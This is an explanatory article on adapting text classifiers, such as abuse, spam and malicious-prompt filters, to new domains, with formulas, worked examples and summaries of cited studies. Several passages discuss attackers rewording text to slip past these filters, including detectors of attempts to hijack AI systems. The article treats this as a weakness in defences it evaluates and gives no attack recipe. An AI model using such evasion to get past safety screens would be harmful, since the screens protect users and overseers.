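# Robustness of domain-adapted text classifiers to distribution shift and adversarial rewording

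## What does it mean to adapt a text classifier to a new domain?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or abusive and acceptable comments. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. Labelling takes time and money, so an organisation often has labels for one body of text but needs to classify another. Domain adaptation is the set of methods for making a classifier trained on the first body of text work on the second. All of these methods rely on something learned from the first still being true in the second. Whether they can safely rely on this matters most for classifiers that screen for abuse, spam and harmful requests to AI systems, because some of the people writing those texts want the classifier to fail.

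The moderators of an online forum might label thousands of comments as abusive or acceptable, and a programmer might train a filter on those comments that the owner of a second forum then wants to use. The first forum is the source domain, the body of text that supplied the labels. The second is the target domain, the body of text on which the classifier must work. Any difference between the text a classifier was trained on and the text it classifies in use is a distribution shift.

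### How a filter learns from labelled comments

Training is a search for the classifier that makes the cheapest mistakes on the labelled examples. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, write the quantity to minimise as an average over n examples:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a comment, yᵢ is the moderators' label for it, h is a candidate classifier, and ℓ is a penalty that grows when h(xᵢ) disagrees with yᵢ. The formula averages this penalty over only the n examples. If there are enough examples and they are a fair sample of the comments the filter will later classify, a low average penalty means a low error on those later comments. That inference no longer holds if the examples come from a different forum.

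A program must first turn each comment into numbers called features. The simplest features are word counts, which do not record word order. Each comment gets one number for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all of these numbers are zero. A standard method such as logistic regression then gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word appears mostly in abusive comments and negative if it appears mostly in acceptable ones, and adds up the weights of the words in a comment. Each weight is the simplest form of a word-class association, a measure of how strongly a word indicates a class.

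Neural classifiers replace the counts with features learned during training. Researchers pretrain RoBERTa, one such network, on large amounts of unlabelled text, then train it further on labelled examples. The network passes a comment through a stack of layers. In each layer, the numbers representing each word are updated with information from all the other words, so the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. A last step turns a summary of the whole comment into a probability for each class.

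*Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (Ren, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares word-count models with a Chinese RoBERTa on COLD, a collection of 37,480 Chinese comments from the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the microblog Weibo. Three word-count models labelled about 62% of the test comments correctly and found fewer than a fifth of the offensive ones. Labelling every comment harmless would have scored 60%. RoBERTa's published accuracy is 84.2%, though the published error counts (245 offensive comments missed, 731 harmless ones flagged) imply a figure nearer 82%. The word-count models may have done worse partly because all one-character words were removed before counting, but a large advantage for RoBERTa is to be expected when much of the abuse is sarcastic.

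### Moving the filter

The same researchers ran the trained RoBERTa filter, unchanged, on 500 newly labelled comments from each of four platforms. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 71%. The worst case was Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle-sharing site with no comments in COLD, where the filter caught 24 of 168 offensive comments. Its accuracy there was 65.2%, while flagging nothing would have scored 66.4%. Some of the loss reflects the labels, since annotators agreed only 77.5% of the time. But in an audit of 192 disagreements between filter and label, the filter was wrong in 59% of cases and the label in 18%, and the rest were borderline.

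The filter found only a third of the offensive comments in the new Weibo sample, even though part of COLD came from Weibo. Ren and colleagues suspect that differences in date, topic and data cleaning were responsible. So the website a text comes from is a poor guide to its domain. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, complain that researchers use the word "domain" loosely, for topic, style, genre or whatever a given dataset contains. Kouw and Loog give a narrower, formal definition, in which a domain is a set of possible inputs, a set of possible classes and a probability distribution over the two together. They define domain adaptation as the case where the possible inputs and classes stay the same and only the probabilities change.

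The owner of the second forum has no labels but probably has plenty of comments. Domain adaptation usually exploits exactly this: labelled source text plus unlabelled target text. Sometimes even the unlabelled text is missing, because the forum has not opened yet or because the filter will go to customers whom nobody can name in advance. That harder task is domain generalisation, which Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define as learning from one or several domains a model that works on an unseen one. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) draws the line in the same place: no target samples during training. (Usage wobbles. Ramponi and Plank apply "domain generalization" to several known targets and have another name for unknown ones.)

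Ionescu and Butnaru (2018), in *Transductive Learning with String Kernels for Cross-Domain Text Classification*, tested how much unlabelled text from the target domain helps. They used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, training on three categories and testing on the fourth. A classifier that compared reviews by the character sequences they share, without using any reviews from the target category in training, labelled between 81.9% and 85.1% of reviews correctly. Ionescu and Butnaru then described each review by its similarity to all the others, including the unlabelled target reviews. They also added to the training set the 1,000 target reviews on which the classifier was most confident, with its predicted labels, and retrained it. Together, these changes raised accuracy by about two points in every category. The choice of source category mattered more. The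 original classifier labelled 82.0% of book reviews correctly when trained only on DVD reviews, but 72.4% when trained only on electronics reviews.

### Three kinds of shift

The probability p(x, y) of encountering text x with correct label y can be factored as p(y|x)·p(x) or as p(x|y)·p(y). Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
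|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which texts occur | The correct label for any given text | The new forum discusses cooking, not football; a threat is still a threat. |
| Label shift | The proportions of the classes | What texts of each class look like | One comment in five was abusive on the old forum, one in fifty on the new, with the same insults. |
| Conditional shift | The link between features and class | Possibly nothing | "Sick" is an insult on one forum and praise on a skateboarding forum. |

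Kouw and Loog use "prior shift" for label shift and "concept shift" for a change in p(y|x), the core case of conditional shift. A programmer can estimate the error on the target from source examples alone by weighting each example's penalty by p_T(x, y)/p_S(x, y), where T stands for target and S for source. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) shows how this ratio simplifies. Under covariate shift it becomes p_T(x)/p_S(x), which can in principle be estimated from unlabelled text. Under label shift it becomes p_T(y)/p_S(y). For the forums in the table, each abusive source comment would get a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 and each acceptable one 0.98/0.80, about 1.2. Under concept shift the ratio still depends on both x and y, and Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation is impossible without labelled target data.

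Real transfers often involve more than one kind of shift. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual network on OLID, a set of English posts, and tested it on the English part of another dataset, MLMA. Macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight however rare it is, fell from 0.795 to 0.431. They attribute the drop mainly to different annotation standards, which would be conditional shift. OLID's labels centre on open profanity and insults, while MLMA's also cover a lot of indirect discrimination. But roughly a third of OLID posts are offensive, compared with 88% of the MLMA test posts, so there was also a severe label shift, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

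### The stability assumption, and writers who break it on purpose

Any method that adapts a classifier without target labels has to assume that something stays the same between source and target. Under the stability assumption, this is the association between words and classes, or between learned features and classes when features replace words. For example, if "idiot" indicated abuse on the old forum, it is assumed to indicate abuse just as strongly on the new one. Some methods factorise a matrix that records which words occur in which documents, and apply the assumption to the link between classes and word clusters, which are groups of words treated as expressing one concept. Neural methods apply it to internal features. *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers* (2018) uses the covariate-shift form of the assumption, in which the mix of texts can change but the label's dependence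 on the text is fixed.

Covariate shift in texts may not remain covariate shift in the features a classifier uses. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) cites a result that covariate shift is preserved under a change of representation only if the change is invertible, meaning the original text can be recovered from the features. Word counts don't meet this condition. Suppose that members of the second forum often quote an insult to report it. Each full comment has the same correct label on either forum. But the insult is weaker evidence of abuse on the second forum, so the covariate shift in texts has become a conditional shift in words.

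The shifts described so far are unintentional. In adversarial rewording, a writer deliberately changes the wording of a text to make the classifier get it wrong, while keeping the text's meaning or purpose. The correct label stays the same, so this also resembles covariate shift, but the new texts are concentrated where the classifier is weakest. An adaptive attacker, who changes tactics in response to the particular classifier or defence, shifts them again after each repair. Spam filters face both kinds of shift. A personal spam filter has to adapt from the mail of many people to the mail of one, which Kouw and Loog use as an example of ordinary adaptation, and spammers also change their tactics to get past it.

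Domain-adversarial training and adversarial training are different methods. In domain-adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict whether a text came from the source or the target domain, and the classifier's features are adjusted until it cannot. This second network is the "adversary", and nobody alters any text. Adversarial training means training on inputs that somebody has altered to cause errors. The methods have different purposes, so success at one is not evidence of success at the other. Some papers nevertheless use the name "adversarial training" for the domain-adversarial method. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes the domain-predicting network under the heading of adversarial training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, lists "adversarial training" in his abstract among the remedies he tried, but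 the body of the paper names the domain-adversarial method.

### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. It can be misleading when one class dominates, as the Xiaohongshu result showed. Recall is the share of abusive comments that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive. (The F1 in macro-F1 is the harmonic mean of these two, computed for each class.) When Ren and colleagues trained their filter further on a few hundred hand-labelled comments that it had got wrong, recall on Xiaohongshu rose from 14% to 49%, but accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.0% because false alarms rose from 30 to about 100. Accuracy counts a missed insult and a wrongly flagged remark equally, but whether the retrained filter is better depends on how harmful each error is.

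Most classifiers produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a comment gets flagged. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged, and it equals the chance that a random abusive comment scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier with a good AUC on a new forum can still filter badly there, because the threshold chosen for the old forum may flag too many or too few comments.

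AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If 100 of 10,000 comments are abusive, and a filter catches 80 of them while flagging 5% of the rest, that is a respectable point on the curve used for AUC. But the filter has also flagged 495 harmless comments, so its precision is only 14%, which lowers AUPRC. *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025) gives the standard advice, in medicine and elsewhere, to prefer AUPRC when the class of interest is rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this as a general rule for choosing between models, and warn that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are already more frequent. AUPRC still better reflects the burden of false alarms. But it also depends on how common abuse is, so its values are not comparable between forums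 with different rates of abuse.

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs after an attacker has altered them within stated limits. If a filter labels 90 of 100 comments correctly, and an attacker who may change a few words in each makes it mislabel 50 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 40%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the limits and the strength of the attack, because a weak attack makes any classifier look robust.

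### Why a random test split flatters a classifier

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled texts, train on most of them and test on the rest. The training and test texts then come from the same sources and share quirks of formatting, topic and date. A classifier can therefore do well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the class. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that such random splits consistently overestimate performance on new data across a range of language tasks.

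In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the tester trains a classifier on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset, so training and test examples never come from the same dataset. Fomin applied this test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, meaning requests for harmful content and attempts to hijack an AI system, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. His main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Its AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with each dataset held out in turn. For three other language models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points.

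Individual datasets varied widely around the average. Of the six for which Fomin could compare accuracy directly, one lost 1.2 points when he held it out and another lost 25.4, though the two accuracy figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognised the dataset could infer the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset up to 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not attribute the whole gap to shortcuts, because disabling the 14 he had identified barely changed the AUC. Holding out a dataset can also remove the only examples of some type of attack, which would hurt even a classifier that used no shortcuts.

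An earlier result on abuse detection also shows that testing on data from the training source can fail to reveal an improvement on other data. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, removed harmless comments peculiar to Wikipedia from a Wikipedia training set. Accuracy on other datasets improved for every class, while results on Wikipedia's own test set did not get worse.

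Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the performance loss in real use if the datasets resemble each other because their makers used similar methods. If the datasets are unlike anything the classifier will encounter in use, the test may err in either direction. The test also measures only the response to a fixed change of source, so a classifier that does well on it may still fail against someone who has studied the classifier and words their text to evade it.

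## How are associations between words and classes carried from one domain to another?

A filter trained on one forum has no weight for an insult used only on a second forum. That insult may still be common in the second forum's unlabelled comments, probably in the same sort of sentence as insults the filter has weights for. Before neural networks became the standard for text classification, researchers found several ways to use this evidence to extend associations between words and classes from words in the labelled data to words missing from it. This section describes structural correspondence learning, co-clustering and a matrix method called MTrick, published between 2006 and 2010, in detail because their stability assumptions are explicit.

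### Pivot words

Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, began with part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, an adjective and so on. They had tagged sentences from the Wall Street Journal and wanted to tag biomedical abstracts. A tagger trained on the newspaper mistook "signal" in "with normal signal transduction" for an adjective. But elsewhere in the abstracts "signal" often comes just before "required", "from" or "for", and the newspaper words in that position include "investment", "buyouts" and "jail", all nouns. Having "required" as the next word is a pivot, a feature that is common and behaves the same way in both domains.

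In product reviews, "excellent" and "disappointing" could serve as pivots. Suppose that kitchen reviews containing "leaks" tend to contain "disappointing", and that book reviews containing "tedious" do too. A classifier trained on book reviews can then treat "leaks" rather like "tedious", although nobody has labelled a single kitchen review. The method has five steps:

1. Choose m pivots. For the tagger, Blitzer and colleagues took words that occur more than 50 times in the unlabelled text of each domain.
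2. For each pivot ℓ, train a linear predictor to guess from the other features whether the pivot is present. This needs no human labels, because the text itself shows whether the pivot is there. The predictor's weights are ŵ_ℓ = argmin_w [Σⱼ L(w·xⱼ, p_ℓ(xⱼ)) + λ‖w‖²], where xⱼ holds the features of example j, p_ℓ(xⱼ) records whether the pivot occurs in it, L is a penalty for guessing wrongly, and the last term keeps the weights small.
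3. Put the m weight vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W. Each row of W now describes one feature by how well it predicts each pivot, so "leaks" and "tedious" have similar rows.
4. Compress W with a singular value decomposition, W = U D Vᵀ, which finds the few directions in which the rows vary most. The first h columns of U, transposed, form a matrix θ that turns any text x into h numbers, θx. Blitzer and colleagues set h to 25 for each of 58 types of feature, and values between 20 and 100 gave much the same results.
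5. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled source text, using the original features x together with the new ones θx.

Each new number is a weighted sum of all the text's features. "Leaks" and "tedious" have similar weights in these sums, so what the classifier learns about the sums from "tedious" also applies to "leaks".

With about 40,000 labelled newspaper sentences, the method raised tagging accuracy on the biomedical text modestly, from 87.9% to 88.9%. It should help most on words that never occurred in the labelled newspaper text, about 3,000 of the 13,000 test words, and on those accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.0%. Some errors were unavoidable because the biomedical annotators used two tags that the newspaper's annotators did not have, and these cover 1.8% of the test words. The method helped more when source labels were scarce, removing 19.1% of the errors with 100 labelled newspaper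 sentences. Labelled target text helped far more. A tagger trained on 500 labelled biomedical sentences and no newspaper text reached 94.5%. Combining those sentences with the adapted newspaper tagger brought accuracy to 96.1%, against 95.6% with the unadapted one.

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, extended the method to classifying product reviews as positive or negative. They chose pivots that were both frequent and informative about the labels in the source category, because a frequent word such as "the" does not indicate the reviewer's opinion. Their Amazon reviews became a standard test collection, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews in each of four product categories, which gives 12 pairs of source and target.

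Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira report that they cut the error due to adaptation by 46% on average compared with an unadapted classifier, and by 30% compared with the 2006 version of the method. The error due to adaptation is the extra error that comes from training on another category instead of the target category. If a classifier trained on kitchen reviews gets 15% of kitchen reviews wrong, and one trained on book reviews gets 25% wrong, the extra error is 10 points, and a 46% cut lowers the book-trained classifier's error to 20.4%. They also found a measure of similarity between categories that correlated well with how well a classifier could adapt from one to the other, and suggested using it to decide which categories to pay people to label. This fits a later result from Ionescu and Butnaru, whose classifier did much better on book reviews when adapted from DVD reviews than from electronics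 reviews.

The gains from structural correspondence learning also look moderate in a comparison by other researchers. In *Learning Latent Word Representations for Domain Adaptation using Supervised Word Clustering*, Xiao, Zhao and Guo trained classifiers on Reuters news, using all the labelled source stories and 100 labelled target stories. Structural correspondence learning beat plain word counts by 2.6 to 2.9 points of accuracy on each of three tasks.

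The method depends on pivots behaving alike in both domains, and on words that predict the same pivots relating to the class in the same way. It learns one row of W for each word from the pooled unlabelled text of both domains, so "sick", an insult on one forum and praise on the other, gets a single blended description that is accurate for neither. *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Ziser and Reichart, 2016) replaces the separate linear predictors with a three-layer network but still needs pivots.

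### Clustering words and documents together

Co-clustering sorts the whole vocabulary into groups and uses no pivots. In *Co-clustering based Classification for Out-of-domain Documents*, Dai, Xue and colleagues (2007) state their premise as "similar words describe similar categories". More exactly, they assume that the true probability of a class given a word is very close in the two domains. Estimates from the documents can still differ a lot, because some words are missing from one domain.

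Wang, Domeniconi and Hu give the example of a class called "sport", where the labelled source documents are about baseball and the unlabelled target documents are about hockey. If the words in a cluster usually appear in source documents about sport, a target document with many words from that cluster is probably about sport too. Hockey terms that appear in no baseball document can join the cluster because they occur in the same hockey documents as "team" or "season".

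Dai and colleagues turn this into a quantity to minimise with the help of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))]

It is zero when X and Y are independent. Grouping words loses some information, since all the words in a group become interchangeable, and a good grouping loses little. With D for the target documents, W for the words, C for the source classes and a hat for the grouped version of each, the total loss is

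[I(D; W) − I(D̂; Ŵ)] + λ · [I(C; W) − I(C; Ŵ)]

The first bracket is small if grouping the target documents and the words preserves the pattern of which words occur in which documents. The second is small if the word groups preserve the association between words and classes in the labelled source text. The same word groups Ŵ appear in both brackets and are the formula's only link between the source labels and the target documents. The number λ sets the balance between the two brackets.

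The source labels also influence the result through the algorithm's starting point. A naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together the probabilities of individual words, learns from the source documents and gives every target document a rough initial label. These labels form the initial document groups, and a standard clustering program supplies the initial word groups. The algorithm then moves each target document to the group whose typical mix of words is closest to its own. Next, it moves each word to the group that it matches best, based on both the target documents and the source classes in which the word occurs. It repeats these two steps until little changes, which took about five rounds in the experiments. Dai and colleagues prove that the loss never rises from one round to the next, though the search can stop at a grouping that is only locally optimal. At the end, each document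 group receives the class whose mix of word groups it most resembles.

The formula for moving a word multiplies the source part by the word's frequency in the source. For a word that occurs only in the target, this frequency is zero, apart from a small correction that avoids infinite values, so the word's position depends almost entirely on the target documents around it. This is how a hockey term becomes associated with sport through labels on baseball documents.

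Dai and colleagues tested the method on eleven two-class tasks from three collections. One collection, 20 Newsgroups, contains about 20,000 messages from internet discussion groups on computing (comp), recreation (rec), science (sci) and politics and religion (talk). Seven of the tasks are representative of the range. The comparison includes a support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard linear classifier, and two methods that use the unlabelled target documents but treat source and target as samples of the same population.

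| Task | SVM trained on source | Better of the two methods using unlabelled text | Co-clustering | SVM trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comp vs sci | 31.7% | 18.3% | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| sci vs talk | 22.6% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| comp vs talk | 10.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| real vs simulated vehicles | 26.6% | 13.0% | 12.0% | 3.2% |
| organisations vs places (Reuters) | 45.4% | 38.5% | 32.0% | 8.5% |
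| people vs places (Reuters) | 26.6% | 19.2% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| organisations vs people (Reuters) | 29.7% | 29.7% | 23.6% | 10.6% |

Co-clustering had the lowest error of any method without target labels on all eleven tasks. But much of its improvement over the source-trained SVM comes from using unlabelled target documents. On sci versus talk, a method without shared word groups had already reduced the error from 22.6% to 8.3%. The choice of baseline also matters, because naive Bayes without adaptation had an error of only 2.4% on comp versus talk, compared with 10.3% for the SVM.

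Dai and colleagues chose the number of word groups (128) and the value of λ (0.125) by comparing error rates on one of the eleven tasks, auto versus aviation, and used the same settings for the others. Measuring an error rate requires labelled target documents, which the owner of the second forum does not have. Error on that task changed only gradually with either setting, so choosing them this way probably did not inflate the results by much.

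The gap between the last two columns measures how far co-clustering fell short of a classifier trained on the target domain. On comp versus sci, co-clustering made more than ten times as many errors.

### MTrick and the shared table of associations

Co-clustering puts each word in one group that is the same in both domains, so "sick" has to go with either the insults or the praise. *Exploiting associations between word clusters and document classes for cross-domain text categorization* (Zhuang, Luo and colleagues, 2010) removed this restriction. Its method, MTrick, lets a word belong to different clusters in different domains and requires only the link between clusters and classes to stay the same.

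MTrick starts from a table X with a row for each word and a column for each document, whose entries record how often the word occurs in the document. It approximates this table by a product of three smaller ones, none of which may contain a negative number:

X ≈ F S Gᵀ

F has a row for each word and a column for each word cluster, and records how strongly each word belongs to each cluster. S has a row for each cluster and a column for each class, and records how heavily each class uses each cluster. G has a row for each document and a column for each class, and records how far each document belongs to each class. Written out for word w and document d, the approximation is

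X(w, d) ≈ Σₖ Σ_c F(w, k) · S(k, c) · G(d, c)

A word should be frequent in a document if the document's class uses some cluster heavily and the word is prominent in that cluster. The source and target factorisations each have their own F and G but share the same S, which is the stability assumption in matrix form. The new forum may have its own insults and its own proportion of abusive comments, as long as abusive comments use the cluster of insults about as heavily as on the old forum.

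MTrick searches for all five tables at once by minimising

‖Xₛ − Fₛ S Gₛᵀ‖² + (α/nₛ) · ‖Gₛ − G₀‖² + β · ‖Xₜ − Fₜ S Gₜᵀ‖²

where the subscripts s and t stand for source and target, nₛ is the number of source documents, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a table. The outer terms measure how badly each product reproduces the word counts of its domain. The middle term compares Gₛ with G₀, which contains the labels that people gave to the source documents, and α determines how firmly it holds Gₛ to them. β sets how much the target counts for in the total.

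The labels affect the target documents indirectly, through S. G₀ fixes the classes of the source documents, so the source term can be small only if S describes each class in terms of word clusters. The target term contains the same S, so making it small requires finding cluster memberships for the target's words and class memberships for its documents that, combined with S, reproduce the target's word counts.

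Finding the best five tables together is hard, but improving one while holding the other four still is easy. MTrick therefore goes round them in turn. Its rule for the target documents multiplies every entry of Gₜ by a correction factor:

Gₜ ← Gₜ · √[ (Xₜᵀ Fₜ S) / (Gₜ Sᵀ Fₜᵀ Fₜ S) ]

The multiplication, division and square root apply entry by entry. The numerator compares the actual words of each document with the description of each class, and the denominator does the same for the words that the current product predicts. If the actual words match a class better than the predicted words do, the factor is above 1 and the document's membership in that class grows. If they match it worse, the membership shrinks. Multiplying by a positive factor can never make an entry negative. The rules for Fₛ, Fₜ and Gₛ have the same form, except that the one for Gₛ includes a pull towards the labels. The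 rule for S combines evidence from both domains:

S ← S · √[ (Fₛᵀ Xₛ Gₛ + β Fₜᵀ Xₜ Gₜ) / (Fₛᵀ Fₛ S Gₛᵀ Gₛ + β Fₜᵀ Fₜ S Gₜᵀ Gₜ) ]

The target documents thus influence the associations that decide their class. After each round the program rescales the rows of each G so that a document's memberships add up to 1. When the tables stop changing, each target document gets the class with the largest entry in its row of Gₜ. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, but as with co-clustering, the result depends on the starting values. For Gₜ, these are the predictions of an ordinary classifier trained on the source.

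The starting point can determine whether the labels come out right or reversed. Suppose there are two clusters and two classes, and S has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). If we take any solution for the target and exchange the two clusters in Fₜ and the two classes in Gₜ, the product Fₜ S Gₜᵀ is unchanged. The fit is therefore equally good, but every document now has the opposite label. The target's word counts cannot show which solution is right, so the choice depends on the starting values, which place the search nearer to one solution than to the other. Real tables S have more clusters and are less symmetrical, which makes a complete reversal less likely, but a starting classifier that does little better than guessing is still a risk.

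### A worked example

A filter with only two word clusters is enough to show what shared associations can achieve. One cluster contains insults, and the other contains every other word. On the old forum, the labelled comments give these proportions:

| | Abusive comments | Acceptable comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the insult cluster | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All other words | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Naive Bayes is easier to use than matrix fitting for scoring a single comment. Xiao and colleagues describe a naive Bayes model in which a class determines how often each cluster appears and a cluster determines which of its words appears. The probability of a word given a class is then the sum over clusters of P(word | cluster) · P(cluster | class), where the values of P(cluster | class) are the table S with its columns scaled to add up to 1. If each word belongs to one cluster, P(word | cluster) is the same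 for both classes and cancels out when the filter compares them, leaving the ratio of the two numbers in the cluster's row.

Suppose that abusive and acceptable comments are equally common, and that a five-word comment contains three insults. Each insult is 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely in an abusive comment as in an acceptable one, and each other word is 0.4/0.9 times as likely. Adding the logarithms gives the score:

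3 · ln 6 + 2 · ln(0.4/0.9) = 5.38 − 1.62 = 3.75 (from unrounded values)

A score above zero means the comment is more likely abusive than not, so the filter flags it. Here the odds of abuse are about 43 to 1, a probability of 97.7%.

Suppose we now use the filter on a forum whose members use insults that were not in the filter's training data. If the filter skips unknown words, only the two ordinary words count, and an equally abusive comment scores 2 · ln(0.4/0.9) = −1.62. This gives a 16.5% probability of abuse, so the filter lets the comment through. If it instead treated the unknown words as ordinary ones, the score would fall to −4.05 and the probability to 1.7%.

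The new forum's unlabelled comments can repair this. If the unfamiliar words keep appearing in the same comments as insults that both forums use, a clustering method can put them in the insult cluster. The row (0.6, 0.1) then applies to them, and the score returns to 3.75. It can be enough for the method to put just one of the three insults in the cluster and skip the other two, since the score is then ln 6 − 1.62 = 0.17, barely above the threshold.

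The repair works because the example changes F, the membership of words in clusters, but not S. Suppose instead that members of the new forum often quote insults in order to report them, so that insults make up 0.3 of the words in acceptable comments there, rather than 0.1. The correct score for the same comment is now 3 · ln(0.6/0.3) + 2 · ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.96, a probability of 72%. A filter that uses the old table still computes 3.75, a probability of 98%. Better clustering cannot fix this, because the words are already in the right cluster. The repair also depends on insults appearing alongside the usual words, and someone trying to get past the filter can change those words too.

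### How the tests favoured the assumption

Zhuang and colleagues built their main tests from the same newsgroups as Dai and colleagues, but with narrower domains. Each top category, such as sci or talk, has four subcategories. For one task, they used one subcategory each of sci and talk as the labelled source and a different subcategory of each as the target. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose the source and target within each top category, so each pair of top categories yields 12 × 12 = 144 tasks. An average over these tasks is much less sensitive to a lucky choice of subcategories than a result from the single split per pair that Dai and colleagues used.

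Zhuang and colleagues emphasize hard tasks, and report that MTrick can handle some on which the other methods usually do badly. This is useful evidence because the starting values come from a source-trained classifier, and a hard task is one where those values are poor. The reversed-labels example suggests that there is a limit to how poor they can be before the method fails.

In Dai and colleagues' results, co-clustering helped less on Reuters stories than on newsgroups, removing 21% to 35% of the source-trained SVM's errors on the Reuters tasks and 59% to 85% on the newsgroup tasks. The overall difference in wording between domains does not explain this, because it was smaller for Reuters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence they measured, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.3 for the Reuters tasks and between 0.85 and 1.10 for the newsgroups. One likely reason for the smaller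 improvement is that the Reuters classes are harder to tell apart by their words, since even an SVM trained on the target domain misclassified 8.5% to 11.3% of stories. Another is that the subcategories of "places" are individual countries, and the words that mark a story about one country may reveal little about another.

All of these tests draw source and target from the same top-level categories. A message in sci.space counts as "sci" because the organisers of the newsgroups put that group under the same heading as sci.med, and the classifier has to recover that heading. The shared heading makes it likely that words or word clusters indicate the classes in much the same way in both domains, so the stability assumption is largely built into the tests. Dai and colleagues say they split the data this way to make the domains "related but different". High scores therefore show that the methods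 use stable associations well where these exist, but they are weak evidence that such associations exist between two forums with different members and moderators.

Associations between words and classes can change across domains even when the class names stay the same. In Dai and colleagues' comp versus sci task, the labelled science messages in the source came from the groups on cryptography and electronics, while the target's computing messages came largely from groups on PC and Macintosh hardware. Words about circuits and voltages probably indicated science in the source and computing in the target. If so, this reversal would help explain why co-clustering's error on this task, 13.0%, was its highest on any of the newsgroup tasks.

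In *Cross-Domain Labeled LDA for Cross-Domain Text Classification*, Jing, Lu and colleagues (2018) argue that it is too strict to match topics one to one across domains or to build the target's topics from the source's. In their example, the source covers graphics and hockey while the target covers software, commands and baseball, so no exact match exists. The objection also applies to MTrick, whose shared table S uses the same clusters and class associations for both domains. Jing and colleagues instead match groups of topics. Graphics, software and commands belong to a computing group, hockey and baseball belong to a recreation group, and each domain may divide a group into its own topics. Some topics in each group are common to both domains, and these link the topics found in only one.

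This is a weaker assumption, because it requires only that each class has something in common across the two domains. Jing and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on both the newsgroups and Reuters. They define the groups by document label, so every group exists in both domains whenever the two have the same classes. The common topics may still indicate different classes in the two domains, and their newsgroup tests again divided the subcategories of each top category between source and target.

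## How do neural classifiers adapt, and how much do they gain?

MTrick links words to clusters separately in each domain, but links clusters to classes the same way in both. A neural classifier also goes from words to classes in two steps. Its lower layers turn a text x into a list of numbers f(x), called learned features, and its last layer turns these into a probability for each class. The stability assumption now concerns the last layer. A comment with given feature values must be as likely to be abusive on the new forum as on the old one, that is, p_S(y | f(x)) = p_T(y | f(x)).

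Whether that holds depends on which features the network learns. A network trained only on labels from the old forum may well learn shortcuts. Most neural adaptation methods use unlabelled target text to steer training towards features that also work on that text.

### Features that hide the domain

Suppose the old forum is about football, and most of its abuse appears in arguments about referees. A network trained there may learn a feature that responds to mentions of referees. This feature doesn't help on a cooking forum, and it reveals which forum a comment came from. Domain-adversarial training removes such features by penalising any that reveal the domain.

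The standard version comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their network has a feature extractor with parameters θ_f and two outputs that both read its features. The label predictor (θ_y) guesses the class, and the domain classifier (θ_d) guesses whether the text is from the source or the target. Training looks for a balance point of

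E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ · L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

L_y is the average penalty for predicting the wrong class on the labelled source texts. L_d is the penalty for wrong guesses about the domain of both source and target texts, and λ sets its weight. The label predictor and the feature extractor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. Because L_d has a minus sign in E, the domain classifier raises E by guessing the domain well, and the feature extractor lowers E by making those guesses worse. Training can also use unlabelled target comments, because L_d requires only the name of the forum each comment came from.

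Each training step changes the feature extractor by

θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

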